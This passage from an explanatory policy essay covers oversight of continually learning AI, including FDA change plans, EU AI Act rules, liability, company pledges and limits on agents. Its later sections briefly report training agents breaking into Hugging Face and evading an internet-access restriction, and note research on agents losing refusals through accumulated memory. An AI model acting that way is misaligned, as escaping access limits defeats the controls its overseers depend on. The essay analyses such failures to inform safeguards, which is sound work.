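The maker would have to apply again if it also wanted the program to look for tumours, because the FDA had not agreed to that change. The average score alone would not have shown the fault in step 3, just as average scores did not show the loss of rare cases in the hospital study by Cagan and colleagues. The plan caught the fault because somebody had thought about scanners in advance. It would have missed a fault that affected only patients with a rare type of skull injury, unless it mentioned those patients.

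Reusing the reserved scans would also weaken the test, as happened with the 50 tasks that the Darwin Gödel Machine used to choose among its agents. A good plan would therefore require fresh scans or limit how often the maker can use the same ones.

This procedure mostly suits a series of frozen versions. The FDA's guidance allows a plan to include automatic changes, and changes that differ between hospitals, so it does not rule out a device that adapts where it is used. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency observed that the AI devices it had authorised by then were typically "locked", meaning that the same input always gave the same result, unlike devices that learn continuously. That observation is too old to show whether any device authorised since then learns continuously from its own patients, and authorisation of a change plan is not evidence that one does.

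Continuous learning would also make the plan harder to carry out. In the example, specialists labelled every scan. A program that learned after each patient would have to learn from whatever the hospital recorded, and if both the program and the doctor missed a bleed, the hospital would record the scan as healthy.

### What European law requires of systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they learn after release. Its definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), includes those that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the word "may" means that it also covers models that stay fixed.

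The specific duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. For those that continue to learn in use, Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, or to reduce the risk of them as far as possible. For example, if a lender's system wrongly rejected applicants from one district, it would receive no repayment records from them to show that it had been wrong.

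Article 43(4) resembles the American plan. It lets a provider obtain permission for a range of changes by describing that range before the learning begins. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But when a system keeps learning, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

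This is more useful when the description is specific. An inspector can check a description such as "The system will adjust these twelve settings, and its error rate will stay below 2% for each group of applicants", whereas "The system will improve through use" would permit almost anything.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies therefore do not yet have to comply with these rules for controlling learning systems, although such systems are already in use.

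An online shop's customer-service agent would probably not be high-risk, so Articles 15(4) and 43(4) would not apply to its refund habit even after those dates. Since August 2025, the Act has placed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They must document how they built and tested their models, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, including risks from the models' use.

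The EU AI Act's computation thresholds fit agents with memories rather badly. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most powerful class if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A business that modifies someone else's model can become responsible as its provider, but the European Commission's guidance suggests this normally happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. An agent can write notes for years without using any training computation. Yet Shao and colleagues found that an agent can stop refusing many requests it used to refuse, without any change to its weights.

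The provider's duty to consider risks from use covers some of this danger. A company that sells a model with a memory can test what happens as the memory fills up. But it can't test the notes that a particular shop's agent will write, and the shop has no matching duty to test them.

### Who should pay when learning goes wrong

Liability for damage would cover both kinds of system without anyone having to classify them. The October 2026 column in Mint proposes strict liability, under which businesses that deploy continually learning models would pay for harm the models cause, whatever precautions the businesses had taken. The columnist wants India to adopt this first.

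The column's comparison with electricity companies, whose liability ends at the meter, is imperfect because a learning model, unlike electricity, keeps changing after it reaches the customer. The developer writes the rule for updating the model, but the rule is applied to customer records the developer never sees. The harm comes from the rule and the records together. A hospital can choose what its model learns from, but it can't tell from the weights what the model has learned.

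The developer would also struggle to meet the column's condition for escaping liability, which is that its guardrails survive further learning. Even the best protection that Guo and colleagues tested let a model become less safe with each new subject it learned. If courts applied the condition strictly, developers would remain liable for most continually learning models. If courts accepted a reasonable effort instead, customers would pay for failures they could not prevent.

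Strict liability works best when the business can afford the damage. The hospital in the earlier example stood to lose £50 million, so safeguards that prevented 40% of a loss with a 10% chance of occurring were worth £2 million to it. A firm with only £1 million can't lose more than that, so the same safeguards are worth at most

10% × 40% × £1 million = £40,000

If they cost £200,000, the firm will take the risk and leave its victims uncompensated. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to pay would want to know how the firm checks its updates.

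National Law Review suggests borrowing from financial regulation, where a broker remains responsible for its automated trading systems and must name the people who supervise them. A firm with a highly autonomous AI system would name a senior person with authority to pause it, and would require documented human approval before the system modified itself. Supervision would be light for a program that drafts emails and strict for one that can change its own code.

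Requiring a named person to sign off on every modification is a sensible way to get someone to look at it. Adams might have lived if one person on the ground had been responsible for stopping the flight when the data looked wrong. But this is practical only when modifications are rare, because a manager who approves notes all day will stop reading them carefully. It would be better for the named person to approve the limits within which the agent may change, and to examine the cases that fall outside them.

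### What AI companies have promised and done

AI companies have mostly made promises about training new models. For several years Anthropic was committed to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed this pledge in February 2026. Transformer and Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This decision is defensible, because the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on. But a company rarely has a large lead when competition is fierce, so the promise is now weakest when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic still publishes its safety plans and risk reports, which let outsiders see what it is doing but don't commit it to stopping.

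OpenAI has paused training, but only after something went wrong. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August 2026. In September an agent in another training run got around a restriction on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluation and any use of them with tools.

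These pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work at short notice. They are weaker evidence that such a company puts control first, because the safeguards had already failed when OpenAI chose to stop, and no outside body could have required it to.

Other proposals that year concerned the pace of development across the industry, including the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* and OpenAI's call in September for safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is an organised argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long used them. The developer has to explain why it believes the system is safe, so reviewers can challenge each step of the argument without waiting for an accident.

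None of these measures was designed for a system that learns from its customers. Anthropic's old pledge and the calls for pacing concern the development of new models. OpenAI's training pauses apply to changes in weights before release, though its September pause also covered some use of finished models. A company could keep all these promises while millions of copies of a released model kept adding to their memories.

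A safety case could cover this kind of learning, but it would need a different argument. A developer can argue that a frozen model passed its tests, but for a model that keeps learning, the developer would have to argue either that every version the update rule is likely to produce will be safe, or that a check will catch the unsafe ones. Rohrs and colleagues showed how easily an argument that every version will be safe can rest on an assumption that no real machine satisfies. The other argument depends on the check, which people can at least test by deliberately feeding it bad updates.

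### Setting limits before the learning starts

The more successful of these arrangements let a system change within limits that people set beforehand. NASA let its rocket's controller adjust how strongly it responded but not replace the fixed controller underneath. The FDA lets a maker improve a program for its existing use, subject to agreed tests, and Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act does much the same for high-risk systems. In each case the people responsible examine the range of permitted changes once, which takes much less work than reviewing the whole system again after every change.

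It works well for a device with one task because people can describe the task. Specialists can usually tell whether a brain scan shows a bleed, for example. The possible errors are few, and the maker can list the groups of patients and types of scanner that matter. If there are 12 combinations of patient group and scanner type, and each needs 300 tests, the maker must run 3,600 tests for each new version.

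A general-purpose agent might do a thousand kinds of job. With the same 12 combinations for each, it would need 3.6 million tests, and these would still miss jobs its users haven't thought of yet. Many of the jobs have no agreed right answer. Two good lawyers can disagree about a contract, and a customer may be pleased with advice that harms her. The developer also can't assume that a change made for one job won't affect the others, since the models that Shao and colleagues examined became less safe while practising ordinary coding.

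Limits on new uses are harder to apply to a general assistant than to a medical device. The FDA can refuse to let a bleed detector start diagnosing tumours because that is clearly a new use. But a general assistant that starts giving advice on tumours is doing what its maker sold it to do, and a limit on new uses would remove the versatility that makes it worth buying.

The business that deploys an agent can set narrower limits than the developer can, because it knows what the agent is for. An online shop whose agent answers questions about orders can cap refunds at £20 a customer and £500 a day, and give the agent no access to other customers' addresses. If these limits sit in software that the agent can't change, it can give away at most £3,500 a week in refunds however badly it learns, so the shop doesn't have to predict what it will learn.

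Limiting what a system can do works less well as its job gets larger. A hospital can't cap a system's drug orders tightly enough to rule out harm, because a dose that is safe for one patient may kill another. An agent that runs a business needs permission to spend money, write to strangers and install software. Its owner can still require approval for the most dangerous actions, but each permission that makes the agent more useful also increases the harm it could do after learning the wrong lesson.
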